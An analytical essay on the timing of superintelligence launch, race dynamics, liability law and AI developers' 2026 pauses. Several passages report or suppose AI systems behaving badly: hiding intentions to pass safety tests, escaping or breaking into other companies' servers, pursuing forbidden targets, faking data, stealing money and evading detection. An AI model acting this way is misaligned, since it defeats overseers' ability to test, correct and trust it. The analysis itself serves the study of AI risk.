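Suppose that launching the system now carries a probability P of catastrophe, and that safety work reduces P at a rate of s a year. In the meantime there is a background hazard, m, which is the yearly chance of losing the benefits of a successful launch for some other reason. Waiting a little longer gains s × P, the reduction in launch risk. It costs m × (1 − P), because a disaster in the meantime only matters if the launch would have succeeded. The developer should wait as long as the gain is larger than the cost and launch when they are equal, which happens when

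P = m/(m + s).

Suppose P starts at 20%, s is 20% a year and m is 2.5% a year. At first, each year of waiting reduces the launch risk by 4 percentage points and adds 2 points of other risk, so the developer should wait. The two are equal once P falls to 0.025/0.225, or about 11%, which takes about 2.9 years. The chance of a good outcome is 80% with an immediate launch, about 83% after 2.9 years, and about 76% after ten years, so waiting ten years is worse than not waiting at all.

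The best time to launch depends heavily on what counts as the background hazard. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, describes a 2021 model by Binder that weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against the accumulated background risk. For Binder, this is the risk of human extinction from other causes, such as engineered diseases or nuclear war, and he uses 0.1% a year in an example. If m is set to that figure and the other numbers stay the same, the developer should wait about 18.5 years and launch at a risk of about 0.5%.

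In Bostrom's model, the hazard m is the ordinary mortality of people alive today. He assumes that they have 40 years left on average, which makes m 2.5% a year. He also assumes that superintelligence could cure ageing, so during each year of delay, people die who would otherwise have lived to benefit. About 170,000 people die every day, so roughly 180 million would die during a delay of 2.9 years. Superintelligence might not have saved all of them, but anyone who favours delay has to accept that waiting could lead to a great many deaths.

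Binder's model also implies that safety research can hasten a launch that humanity should delay. Suppose a government puts its own chance of destruction at 1% a year, perhaps because it fears a nuclear war, and safety work reduces the launch risk by 10% a year. By the same formula, the government would launch at a risk of about 9%, but humanity as a whole, facing a 0.1% annual hazard, should wait until the risk is about 1%. If researchers publish a technique that cuts the risk from 15% to 8%, the government launches at once instead of waiting at least a few more years.

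### Bostrom's case for a late pause

Bostrom starts with a much cruder choice, between launching superintelligence now and never launching it. He assumes that success would reduce everyone's mortality to that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then raises average life expectancy if (1 − P) × 1,400 is more than 40, which is true for any P below about 97%. Readers focused on this number, but Bostrom has said he does not mean it as an acceptable level of risk. The calculation leaves out the option of waiting and assumes that people value their thousandth year as much as their next.

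His later models drop these assumptions one by one. In the fullest versions, people care less about years in the distant future, by 3% a year. They also value life after a successful launch at twice the value of life now, and they dislike gambling with the years they already have. Bostrom then divides the time before launch into phases:

- **Phase 1** is the time before AGI exists. Researchers can study weaker systems and work on theory, and they reduce the risk by 5% or 10% a year.
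- **Phase 2a** begins when AGI exists but nobody has yet put it into wide use. Researchers can examine the real system and use it to help them, so the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year. This lasts for 0.3 years, or about 110 days.
- **Phase 2b** lasts for another year, in which the risk falls by 25%.
- **Phase 2c** lasts for five years, in which progress returns to 5% or 10% a year because researchers have already solved the easier problems.
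- **Phase 2d** goes on indefinitely at 2% a year.

Bostrom calls the burst at the start of Phase 2 a "safety windfall". Phase 2a alone cuts the risk by about 30%, and Phases 2a and 2b together cut it by almost half.

These rates imply a value of v for each phase. A rate of 70% a year compounds about 11 times as fast as 10% a year, so each week of Phase 2a is worth about 11 weeks of Phase 1. In Phase 2b the ratio drops to 2.7, and in Phase 2c it is 1. If Bostrom is right about how the rates change, late time is worth much more than time now for a few months and then hardly more, a difference that a single average for v would hide.

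*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best pause for eight scenarios. In one of them, AGI would arrive in five years if nobody hurried, and the risk falls by 10% a year until then:

| Risk if launched today | Best pause once AGI exists | Best launch date if developers can also hurry |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 5 years early |
| 5% | 1.5 months | 4.7 years early |
| 20% | 3.6 months | 3.7 years early |
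| 50% | 1.3 years | 11 months early |
| 80% | 3 years | 3 years late |
| 95% | 4.5 years | 4.5 years late |

The last column counts from the day AGI would have arrived without any hurry. Many of the best pauses end exactly at the end of a phase. A pause of 3.6 months covers all of Phase 2a, and one of 1.3 years covers Phase 2b as well. After that, in most scenarios, waiting reduces the risk too slowly to make up for the deaths and delayed benefits.

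Bostrom summarizes this as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that developers should get to AGI quickly and then be ready to pause before they use it widely. At first sight, this seems to strongly support giving up time now to have more of it later.

But the model doesn't show that hurrying makes AI safer. In the row for a 20% initial risk, developers who don't hurry cut the risk to 11.8% in Phase 1 and to 8.2% in Phase 2a, and launch after 5.3 years. Developers who hurry skip Phase 1, pause for 1.3 years, and launch at a risk of 10.5%. Despite the higher risk of catastrophe, hurrying is better in the model only because the benefits arrive four years sooner, when more of the people now alive can enjoy them. The windfall comes whenever AGI comes, so nobody has to hurry to get it. Someone who cared only about avoiding a catastrophe would choose both the slow Phase 1 and the pause.

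Hurrying might not make the pause possible either. Bostrom lets his decision-maker choose how long to pause, but a real developer has competitors. He expects the leading developer to be a few months ahead. With the typical lead of 49 days, a developer that paused alone would get through less than half of Phase 2a. That would cut the risk by about 15%, for instance from 20% to 17%.

### How a pause can go wrong

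Bostrom lists many ways a pause, or even a campaign for one, could do harm. If a pause comes too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse to pause again when it would help. The work may move to countries or companies that care less about safety. If the rules exempt national security, AI development may shift from civilian companies to the military. Governments may cheat on an international agreement or accuse each other of cheating. A pause that stops AI development but lets hardware and algorithms improve can end in a sudden jump in AI capabilities. A pause meant to be short may also become permanent, in which case nobody gets the benefits of AI.

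One critic answered that most of these were straw men, and that the danger of pausing too early might have been real in 2023 but was unlikely in 2026. That seems fair about the timing, since the models have become much more capable. It is a weaker reply to the worries about cheating and military development, which don't depend on the year.

Bostrom prefers a pause in which the leading developer uses up its own lead. Such a pause needs no new authority to enforce it and ends automatically when a competitor catches up. If the case for more precautions is clear enough, the competitor might agree to stop as well. He also thinks the United States and China could suspend large training runs for a fixed period, perhaps with inspectors checking that their biggest data centres are idle. He adds that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

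### Whose lives the model counts

The recommendation to hurry comes largely from counting only people who are alive today. Bostrom states this restriction openly and leaves the interests of future generations for later work. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls the statement a "deniability clause" because it lets Bostrom tell anyone upset by the conclusions that they are only the result of a calculation. Häggström thinks Bostrom is still responsible for choosing which calculation to publish first. He also fears what would happen if policymakers took the paper literally. The paper was already reaching people outside the field in February 2026, when the economics blog Marginal Revolution presented its abstract in *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026).

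Häggström has a further objection that would hold even if only existing people mattered. Many of them, himself included, care about what happens after they die. The model gives this concern no weight, since it counts the length and quality of people's lives and very little of what they want. He doubts that an average person would accept even a 1% chance of being killed by AI in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

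Bostrom has replied that he doesn't endorse this moral view as the whole truth, but thinks it may be one component of a more plausible view and that its implications are worth working out. He also pointed out that governments spend far more on present citizens than on future ones. His critics answered that caring less about future people is very different from not caring whether humanity goes extinct, which seems right. Governments plan for nuclear waste to stay buried for centuries, which would make no sense if they gave the future no weight.

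Even a modest concern for future generations can justify a much longer delay. Suppose that launching today would carry a 50% risk of extinction and that safety work reduces this risk by 5% a year. In the simplest version of Bostrom's timing model, the best plan is to wait about 9 years and launch at a risk of 32%, which gives people an average of 774 more years of life. One commenter suggested asking what would happen if people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. They could then wait about 22 years and launch at about 16%, half the risk, and would still expect almost 700 more years of life.

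Another reader objected to a footnote in which Bostrom lets P stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. If only present lives count, a 30% chance of killing everybody is equivalent to killing 30% of people for certain so that the rest can live for centuries. Most people would call the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares at all about future generations should find the first worse, because the second leaves survivors who can have children. Bostrom answered that killing a random group of people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the numbers are the same. That distinction is reasonable, but it relies on moral considerations that the model leaves out.

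Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, which he considers a better comparison than Russian roulette. Häggström's last complaint is that a surgeon asks for the patient's consent first. He wants the support of a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't demand that everyone agree, since that would amount to a ban. Bostrom himself shows that agreement would be difficult, because old, sick and poor people have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose, whereas young and healthy people have less reason to hurry.

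The best pause is also longer if mortality falls for reasons other than superintelligence. In the five-year scenario with a 50% risk today, the best pause is 1.3 years. If mortality fell to its post-launch level as soon as AGI existed, the best pause would be 6.1 years. Several readers complained that Bostrom did not estimate how likely medicine is to achieve this without superintelligence. He replied that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to reduce the number of lives lost while waiting.

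The model would not postpone a launch forever, because safety work lowers the risk each year. A reader worried that if waiting three years is best today, it would be best again next year, when a new population would still have an average of 40 years left to live. But if the best plan is to launch when P falls to 11%, a year of safety work brings that point a year closer. Bostrom does see a danger that people will keep finding reasons to delay, but this comes from human psychology and politics, not from the calculation.

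### Whether safety work would speed up

The safety windfall rates of 70% and 25% a year are assumptions that Bostrom chose to illustrate what would happen if progress came early in Phase 2. Nobody can check them against experience, because that would require measuring the probability of an AI catastrophe before and after a period of safety work, and nobody has measured it even once. There is some indirect evidence about the direction of the change.

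Christiano's difficulty testing his ideas on small models supports him, as does OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face break-in. Astra never went after the forbidden targets that GPT-5.6 Sol had pursued. If the improvement is real, OpenAI made it within weeks of seeing the failure in a system that could do serious damage.

But this was a single known failure. The record of 2026 is better evidence that strong models reveal new problems than that developers can solve them quickly. Phase 2a lasts only 110 days, and OpenAI took nearly a quarter of that time just to confirm that Astra was Critical.

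OpenAI's automated graders proved unreliable, so researchers who use models to grade other models have to check the graders too. This takes up some of the time they hoped to save, especially with the strongest models, whose work is the hardest for people to judge.

In Bostrom's model of safety tests, researchers don't know how dangerous their system is. The probability of catastrophe could be any of seven values from 1% to 99%, all equally likely. They run a test each time safety work has cut the risk by another 20%, and the system fails with a probability equal to its remaining risk. At the first test the average risk is 40%, and if the system passes, the researchers can lower their estimate to about 24%.

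This assumes that a dangerous system is more likely to fail the test. Häggström warns that a misaligned superintelligence may well understand its situation and hide its intentions and abilities, and he says growing evidence shows the beginnings of such awareness in present systems. If a dangerous system can recognise a test and always passes it, passing provides no information. The risk is still 40%, but researchers who trust the test will launch believing it is 24%. Late time is then worth much less, because the windfall came mainly from the new opportunity to examine the real system.

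The model also puts all the danger from AI at the moment of launch. But during Phase 2 the system already exists, and researchers are probing it, giving it tasks and using it to help with their work. The models that broke into other companies in 2026 did so at this stage. To illustrate how large the effect could be with an invented number, suppose there is a 10% chance per year that an unreleased AGI escapes or is stolen, with catastrophic results. A pause of 3.6 months would then carry a risk of about 3%. In the scenario where AGI arrives in five years and the risk starts at 20%, the pause reduces the launch risk from 11.8% to 8.2%, or by 3.6 percentage points, so the added risk would cancel most of the benefit.

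Better containment would restore most of the value of time near the end, and developers don't need an AGI to work on containment. They can improve their sandboxes, protect their weights and practise responding to an escape with the models they have today. A developer that rushes to the threshold to gain that value has less time for this work, so it may arrive with a system it can't safely study.

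## Why a developer's incentives might or might not change

So far the use probability, q, has been an illustrative number. Whether real developers would use late time for safety depends largely on what they would gain or lose by it. The reader who defended OpenAI expected the company to change once it recognised the danger, and there are some good reasons to agree.

The most obvious reason a developer's incentives might change is that a catastrophe would kill or ruin the people who caused it. An oil executive can expect to get rich and die before climate change does them much harm, but nobody at an AI company would survive human extinction. Frightened employees could refuse to work on a model or leave, and a few hundred of them may be very hard to replace. Customers don't want a program that breaks into other companies' servers when asked to do their accounts. Judges and legislators also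 take more interest after an accident, which makes careless work more expensive.

These pressures work best against damage that people can see and survive. *How we could stumble into AI catastrophe*, a scenario by Holden Karnofsky, begins with customer-service systems that insult people or give them false information. Companies train this behaviour away because they couldn't sell the product otherwise, and some observers conclude that market pressure is enough to make AI safe. Karnofsky worries that such training improves only what people can observe and leaves the big risks in place. Customers who can spot a rude chatbot can't tell whether its successor would try to seize power.

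### A gamble that pays the company

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion can gain $10 billion by skipping some safety work and launching its next model three months earlier. Skipping the work adds a 0.5% chance of a catastrophe that kills everyone. The company's expected loss is 0.5% of $1 trillion, or $5 billion, which is less than the gain, so it goes ahead. The expected death toll is 0.5% of 8 billion people, or 40 million.

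This company takes full account of its own possible destruction, and it would stop if the risk rose above 1%, because 1% of $1 trillion is $10 billion. It goes ahead because its own value is a tiny part of what everyone stands to lose. The host of the AXRP podcast episode *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024) says that American regulators value a life at about $10 million. At that value, 40 million lives are worth $400 trillion, or 80,000 times the company's expected loss. If the company had to bear that cost, it would skip the safety work only if the risk was below about 1 in 8 million.

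Roughly 15 million people die every three months, and the new model might also save lives. But even if it could prevent every death from the day it arrived, hurrying would cause more than twice as many deaths as it prevented.

Counting the leaders' own lives at the $10 million each that regulators use barely changes the expected loss, since ten executives add only $500,000. But people don't think about their own deaths this way. Someone who owns 2% of the company already has $20 billion, and the early launch would bring them another $200 million at a 1-in-200 risk of dying. Many people would refuse, since the extra money would hardly change their lives. So fear of death could stop a launch that looks profitable for the company, if the people who feel that fear make the decision and believe the risk estimate.

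Leaders can also have personal reasons to hurry. The death rate in Bostrom's model is about 0.6% over three months. A leader who accepted that figure and expected the new AI model to cure ageing would think waiting slightly more dangerous than launching. A healthy forty-year-old is much less likely to die in that time, but may also be thinking of others. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that Dario Amodei has spoken of losing his father to a disease that later became curable.

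### If a rival would do it anyway

Suppose the leaders are 90% sure that a rival will soon launch a model with the same 0.5% risk. They might reason that holding back would avoid only a tenth of the danger. The risk they hold themselves responsible for then falls to 0.05%, the company's expected loss to $500 million, and the expected deaths to 4 million. The company has even more reason to go ahead, and a leader who cares about other people will find it easier to agree to the launch.

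This reasoning holds only if one launch replaces the other, for instance because the first powerful system leaves no use for a second. If both companies launch and the risks are independent, the total risk is almost 1%, and each company adds nearly the full 0.5%. No company's launch has yet stopped its rivals from launching, so the second case looks closer to the present.

A leader may also think its rival is more careless. If the rival's model would carry a 2% risk, getting there first with a 0.5% risk can seem to benefit the public. Two rivals can each believe they are the safer one, though at least one must be wrong. One reader told Karnofsky that praising successful, careful AI projects might lead every company to think it was one, and so continue capabilities research.

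### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how teams respond to each other's risk-taking. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is c − s, so caution slows it down. The team with the highest score wins, and its AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

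A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI succeeds and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival succeeds, the payoff is 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. In the model, teams settle into a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

The simplest case is one where nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own. All teams then choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning is worth e × s more to it than letting a rival win. But it would have won 1/n of the time anyway, and in those cases it has added a risk of ε for nothing. The gain and the loss are equal when

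s = µ/(e × n),

and teams choose full safety if this comes to 1 or more. More teams or more enmity therefore means less safety. A larger µ means more safety, because differences in capability then matter more and a team gains less by cutting corners.

A team's choice of safety level s depends on what it knows about its rivals. If each of n teams knows only its own capability x, it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), where e is the enmity between teams, so stronger teams are more careful than weaker ones. If every team knows every other team's capability, the strongest team wins, but its lead Δ over the second team limits how much safety it chooses. It sets s = Δ/e, up to a maximum of 1. At full enmity (e = 1), a team with a lead of 0.2 accepts an 80% chance of disaster.

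With µ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |

Extra teams usually make the race more dangerous, but not always. If µ is 4, enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk is 4.7% with two teams and 4.0% with five. Only weak teams gamble in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

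In the model, every team knows exactly how much risk it is taking, and none prefers a disaster to a rival's success. They still cut corners, because a team that is careful alone is more likely to lose. This is a serious problem for the reader's defence of OpenAI, which assumes that recognising the danger leads directly to acting on it.

The percentages are not forecasts, because the model is simplified. It has a single race, in which each unit of caution always reduces speed by one unit. In the model, nobody can sue or regulate the teams, customers don't pay extra for safety, and teams can't share safety methods. Armstrong and colleagues note that the model could also include imprecise information, enmity that differs between teams, or a race that unfolds over time.

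The finding that information about rivals can increase the danger is the hardest to apply. In 2013, "Racing to the Precipice" argued that real teams were close to the case where no team knows its own or its rivals' capabilities, since nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Public rankings now show who is ahead and that most leads last only weeks, which is closer to the case where every team knows all the others' capabilities. But secrecy could make it harder for companies to trust each other and reach an agreement. The paper favours merging teams and giving them common aims, which would reduce both the number of teams and the enmity between them. OpenAI's promise to help a rival that is close to AGI would, if kept, remove one team from the race.

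### Why liability stops short of extinction

The company in the invented example would behave differently if it had to pay for the 40 million lives. The law professor Gabriel Weil wants to make companies pay for such harm through tort law, which lets victims sue whoever harmed them. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he argues that current American law can't achieve this. A victim usually has to prove negligence by naming a reasonable precaution that the company failed to take. For an AI system, there may be no known precaution that would have prevented the harm, and the law does not count not building the system as a precaution.

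Even without that obstacle, most of the expected harm comes from disasters that no court could deal with. Nobody would be left to sue after human extinction, and a smaller disaster may cost far more than the company and its insurers can pay. Weil told AXRP that insurance policies usually cover at most about $10 billion, which is enough for 1,000 deaths at $10 million per life. The invented company would be bankrupt at 100,000 deaths, and Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that a bankrupt company has no financial reason to care about still greater harm.

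Weil proposes strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. The law already applies this rule to blasting with dynamite. He would add punitive damages when an AI system causes a modest accident that might easily have been far worse, so that the company also pays for the larger risk.

Weil gives the example of a system with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing a million people and a 1 in a million chance of causing extinction. The expected toll is 100 deaths from the first risk and 8,000 from the second, or $81 billion at $10 million per death. Nobody could collect damages after either disaster, so courts would have to collect this amount after smaller accidents. If the chance of such an accident is 10%, the damages would have to be $810 billion for the company to face the full expected cost. If the chance is 1%, they would have to be $8.1 trillion,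 more than any company is worth.

Weil's remedy therefore relies on small accidents that serve as warning shots, and he concedes that it would work poorly if the people in charge expected few of them. He also worries that companies will learn to prevent these accidents without making a catastrophe much less likely. He would set damages highest where the measures that prevent a small accident would also help prevent a catastrophe.

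Weil would also let legislatures require developers to carry more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities. A developer would then have to persuade an insurer to cover a model before training or deploying it, and the insurer might be more cautious than the developer's leaders. In the invented example, where the expected harm is $400 trillion, no insurer could cover the risk, so the requirement would amount to a ban. Weil seems to intend roughly this, since he wants developers to be as careful as if they owned the world and would lose everything in it.

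An advantage of this approach is that the government doesn't have to know which safety measures work. Weil doubts that even the leading companies know how to build safe systems, and he wants them to have a reason to find out or wait. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, rejects other legal scholars' view that tort law is a gap-filler until better regulation exists. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, warns that strict liability could raise people's insurance costs by more than the added safety is worth to them. This is a good objection for ordinary accidents but a weaker one for extinction, where liability is meant to deter the company and nobody would be left to compensate.

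Insurers are pulling back from covering AI damage. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) cites a report that American state regulators had approved more than 80% of insurers' requests to exclude such damage from corporate policies. In *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, Reti and Weil (2026) suggest catastrophe bonds, whose buyers earn interest but lose their money if a specified disaster happens. These bonds could raise more money than ordinary insurance, but far less than a global catastrophe would cost.

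Most of Weil's proposal would need new legislation, because American courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness and have never based them on harm that didn't happen. In July 2026, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published a model bill along these lines, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*. Tangermann's *OpenAI Backing Law That Protects It When AI Causes Mass Deaths* describes an Illinois bill that would instead shield AI companies from liability for some disasters, including mass deaths and property damage above $1 billion. OpenAI supported the bill, saying that such approaches reduce the risk of serious harm while keeping the technology available. Whatever its merits, such a shield removes part of the expected loss that might make a company stop.

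### Commercial pressure

The invented figures are close to real ones. Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of about $1.1 trillion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, up 47% from the second quarter. The Business Times' *Anthropic targets US$1.4 trillion valuation in blockbuster IPO* gives its annualised revenue as $65 billion at the end of July and $81 billion at the end of October.

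At the October rate, three months of revenue is about $20 billion. If a three-month delay cost Anthropic that much, a company guided only by its own finances would accept a risk of ruin of up to 1.8% to avoid the delay. The $20 billion figure probably overstates the cost, since customers would keep paying for the existing models, but it also leaves out customers who might switch to a rival.

Growth alone needn't make a company more reckless. If the value of three months doubles and the value of the company doubles too, the company should stop at the same level of risk as before. Debts and other fixed obligations can change its incentives, because they come due whether or not the company pauses. Anthropic has committed to about $895 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Goel (2026) reports in *Inside Anthropic's mega $64 billion IPO* that the company warned it will have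 to make many of these payments even if demand falls short.

Anthropic could still afford to pause for a while. It had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sale and a private placement brought in about $105 billion more. Only $69.8 billion of its commitments falls due within twelve months. Amodei has a point when he says that the listing strengthens the company's finances, since a company about to run out of money can't afford to wait. But a long pause would be much harder to survive than a short one, because Anthropic can't meet the rest of its commitments without years of high revenue or more money from investors.

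The listing also gives employees a reason to want the share price to hold up until they can sell. Most existing shareholders can't sell for up to 180 days, and the co-founders can't sell most of their shares for up to a year. Gulf News' *Anthropic jumps 17% in biggest Wall Street IPO ever* reports that the offering made thousands of employees millionaires. An employee who plans to sell in May has reason to fear a pause in April, because it would certainly lower the share price. A serious accident in April would lower it just as much, but probably won't happen. This may weaken one of the better reasons to expect a change, which is that alarmed staff will refuse to cooperate.

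Anthropic has tried to protect itself from its investors. The seven co-founders control 50.1% of the votes, and a separate trust elects four of the seven directors, so public shareholders can't replace a chief executive for slowing down. On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe, and not to give in to business or political pressure. But Anthropic decides how much confidence is enough. Shareholders can also still sell, and a falling share price would make it harder to raise money and keep staff.

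### Waiting for proof

Even on purely selfish grounds, the invented company should stop once it thinks there is a 1% chance of ruin, long before anyone could prove the danger. It would therefore be odd for the company to wait for the "final apocalyptic proof" that worried the environmentalist in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. If a company like this does wait, its leaders are either underestimating the risk or expecting a rival to go ahead anyway.

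A risk that nobody can measure is easy to underestimate. Karnofsky notes that estimates of the risk from misaligned AI range from about 1% to about 99%. A leader with $10 billion at stake can settle on half a percent without lying, just by finding the reassuring experts slightly more convincing than the worried ones and hiring accordingly.

Alexander was thinking of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had collapsed a few months earlier after committing fraud. Many of its people were likeable, and he thought many sincerely believed they were working for the greater good. He wished he had considered that they might be lying, or that their plan might get out of control before they got to the part where they did good. The second possibility is more troubling for AI companies because it doesn't require anyone to be dishonest.

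Karnofsky's scenario shows how a company could misread a fall in AI misconduct. In it, AI systems do much of the company's research, and some of them fake data or steal money. The company trains them to stop, and incidents become rare. One employee charts the decline and concludes that a big enough model should have no incidents. A colleague answers that the systems may just have become better at avoiding detection, which would produce the same chart. The first employee is mainly worried that a competitor will get to market sooner.

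More testing of the same kind wouldn't settle their argument. Karnofsky compares the company to King Lear, who had to guess how his daughters would treat him once they had power over him. An AI system might behave well while people can correct it and badly once they can't, and nobody can safely test for this with a system capable of taking control.

In response to the same scenario, a reader asked whether a company months ahead would know when to stop improving its models and put its resources into safety. Karnofsky replied that people who think about the risks constantly should in theory be able to decide reasonably, but that in practice a lot of work remained to make a pause more likely, including work on safety standards.

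A company can prepare by making a conditional commitment, a promise to take a stated precaution once its models reach a stated level of capability or risk. This lets it choose the level before it has a particular model to sell. Alexander compared this to an oil company making a legally binding promise to change course when warming passes 1.5 degrees, which he would find a little strange but at least somewhat meaningful. Anyone can check a temperature, but an AI company has to judge whether its own model has reached the level, and by then it may already have a launch date.

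### How long developers might hold back

In December 2022, Paul Christiano discussed the likely behaviour of AI companies with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture. Christiano expected safety concerns to delay AI by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in his median bad scenario. He thought institutional, political and social obstacles would make further delay difficult. He also expected companies to put 5% to 50% of their total investment into alignment, depending on how severe the risks looked.

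Alfour agreed with the estimates of delay, largely because the leading companies, OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, were concerned about the risks. He was more pessimistic about how they would spend their money. He expected alignment to get 1% to 5% of investment, and he doubted that funders could tell useful research from useless research, or from public relations after a small accident. If he is right, a company could sincerely change its priorities and still waste most of the late time.

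The two also disagreed about what evidence would make companies slow down. Christiano thought companies were continuing because existing systems posed an extremely small risk, which he considered true at the time. He expected better evidence later. For instance, exercises might show that a real system had some chance of overthrowing its developers. Or a laboratory model might behave well until it was strong enough to overpower its overseer, and then do so without any earlier failed attempts. He thought such results would convince all the leading companies.

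Alfour expected people to dismiss laboratory results because the model in the laboratory was not the one on sale. He also doubted that there would be failed attempts in the real world, since a capable system would wait until it was likely to succeed. Christiano had similar worries. Even if everyone saw the demonstration, the problem might be so hard to fix, or the risk so hard to estimate, that the world would move on after a short delay. A deceptive system might also give no warning, even in the laboratory.

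As a rough illustration, if each three months of delay cost the invented company $10 billion, Christiano's three to six months would cost 1% to 2% of its value, and his one to two years would cost 4% to 8%. On purely selfish grounds, it would accept a delay only if it expected the delay to reduce its chance of ruin by at least as many percentage points. That is a large reduction to expect when the risk still looks subtle. Even the shorter delay is about twice as long as a typical lead, so the company would have to let a rival pass it or persuade the rival to wait too.

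## What developers and governments did as the danger rose

Christiano and Alfour guessed at these delays in December 2022, when the systems they were discussing could do little except write. By November 2026, OpenAI had twice paused training of its most advanced models over safety, but had also released a model that met OpenAI's own definition of Critical. The prediction that developers grow careful once their work becomes dangerous can now be compared with what developers have done.

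### Promises made in advance

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI offered to stop competing with a careful rival that came close to AGI first. The company feared "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", as quoted in *OpenAI's "Planning For AGI And Beyond"*. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving Anthropic, said Anthropic and OpenAI were in such a race. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes him as saying neither company was acting responsibly.

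OpenAI has given no public sign of invoking the clause. On a strict reading it doesn't have to, because the clause applies when a rival gets close to AGI before OpenAI does. That month, OpenAI's leaders were talking about reaching AGI themselves. The clause doesn't cover two companies that are both close, which is when a race is most likely.

Alexander had asked for firmer plans, and he put a reminder in his post to check on 1 March 2024 whether anything had come of the idea. By then OpenAI had published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which tied precautions to the capability levels of its own models. But the Charter's clause was as vague as before.

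Altman's statement of February 2023 also raised independent audits, a limit on how fast the computing power for new models grows, and public standards for when to stop a training run. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them is METR, formerly ARC Evals, the then-new model-testing project that Alexander had guessed Altman was thinking of. No agreement to limit computing power followed, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's total computing power grew 2.2-fold in 2025. In August 2026, OpenAI wrote a rule for stopping its own training runs, but five weeks later it was slow to stop a run when the rule called for it.

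Anthropic's best-known promise, made in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, was to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. It dropped this pledge in version 3.0 of the policy, in February 2026. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones set the pace.

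This is close to what the race model predicts for a team that knows its rivals' capabilities, since such a team is only as careful as its lead allows. It also makes the promise very weak in practice, because most leads last only weeks and Anthropic decides for itself whether a lead is significant. Anthropic weakened the promise as its models became more dangerous, before any of the known break-ins of 2026 and without waiting to see whether it would need the promise. The reader's prediction was about OpenAI, but both companies have much the same incentives.

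OpenAI did better with a narrower promise. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whether or not the company plans to release it. On 7 August, when OpenAI could not yet rule out that Astra was Critical, it stopped all internal work with the model that did not meet its stricter security controls. It did this more than three weeks before it concluded that Astra was Critical, and with no known harm from the model. This is the best case in the record of a developer doing what the reader expected.

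Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI was rewriting the framework now that its models were approaching the thresholds. The company says it wants to cover training more thoroughly, which would make the framework stricter. But Alexander had wanted fixed plans so that nobody could change the criteria when a commitment began to bind. The framework also lets OpenAI's leadership reject the recommendations of its internal safety group, subject to oversight by a board committee.

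### The pauses of summer 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back several kinds of work between July and October:

| What the company held back | When | Before or after harm |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: research runs that could execute code or use internet tools | From late July, with work restarting case by case | After |
| OpenAI: reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, disclosed 18 August | After |
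| OpenAI: its largest planned training run | Until 28 August | After |
| OpenAI: work on Astra below the new security standard | From 7 August | Before any known harm by Astra |
| Anthropic: outside cyber evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks, disclosed 31 August | After |
| OpenAI: all training and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, to 1 October | After an escape with no known damage |
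| OpenAI: public release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October | Before release |

OpenAI's two-week pause applied only to reinforcement learning, the trial-and-error stage of training, and only to the latest models it meant to release. According to Fortune (2026), smaller training runs, evaluations, other research and work on customer products continued during the hold on the largest run.

Still, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research". Engineers had to review the stopped workloads one at a time and rebuild some of them before they could resume. On 18 August a significant number of Astra workloads still had to be moved to more secure systems, and OpenAI was moving safety and alignment work first.

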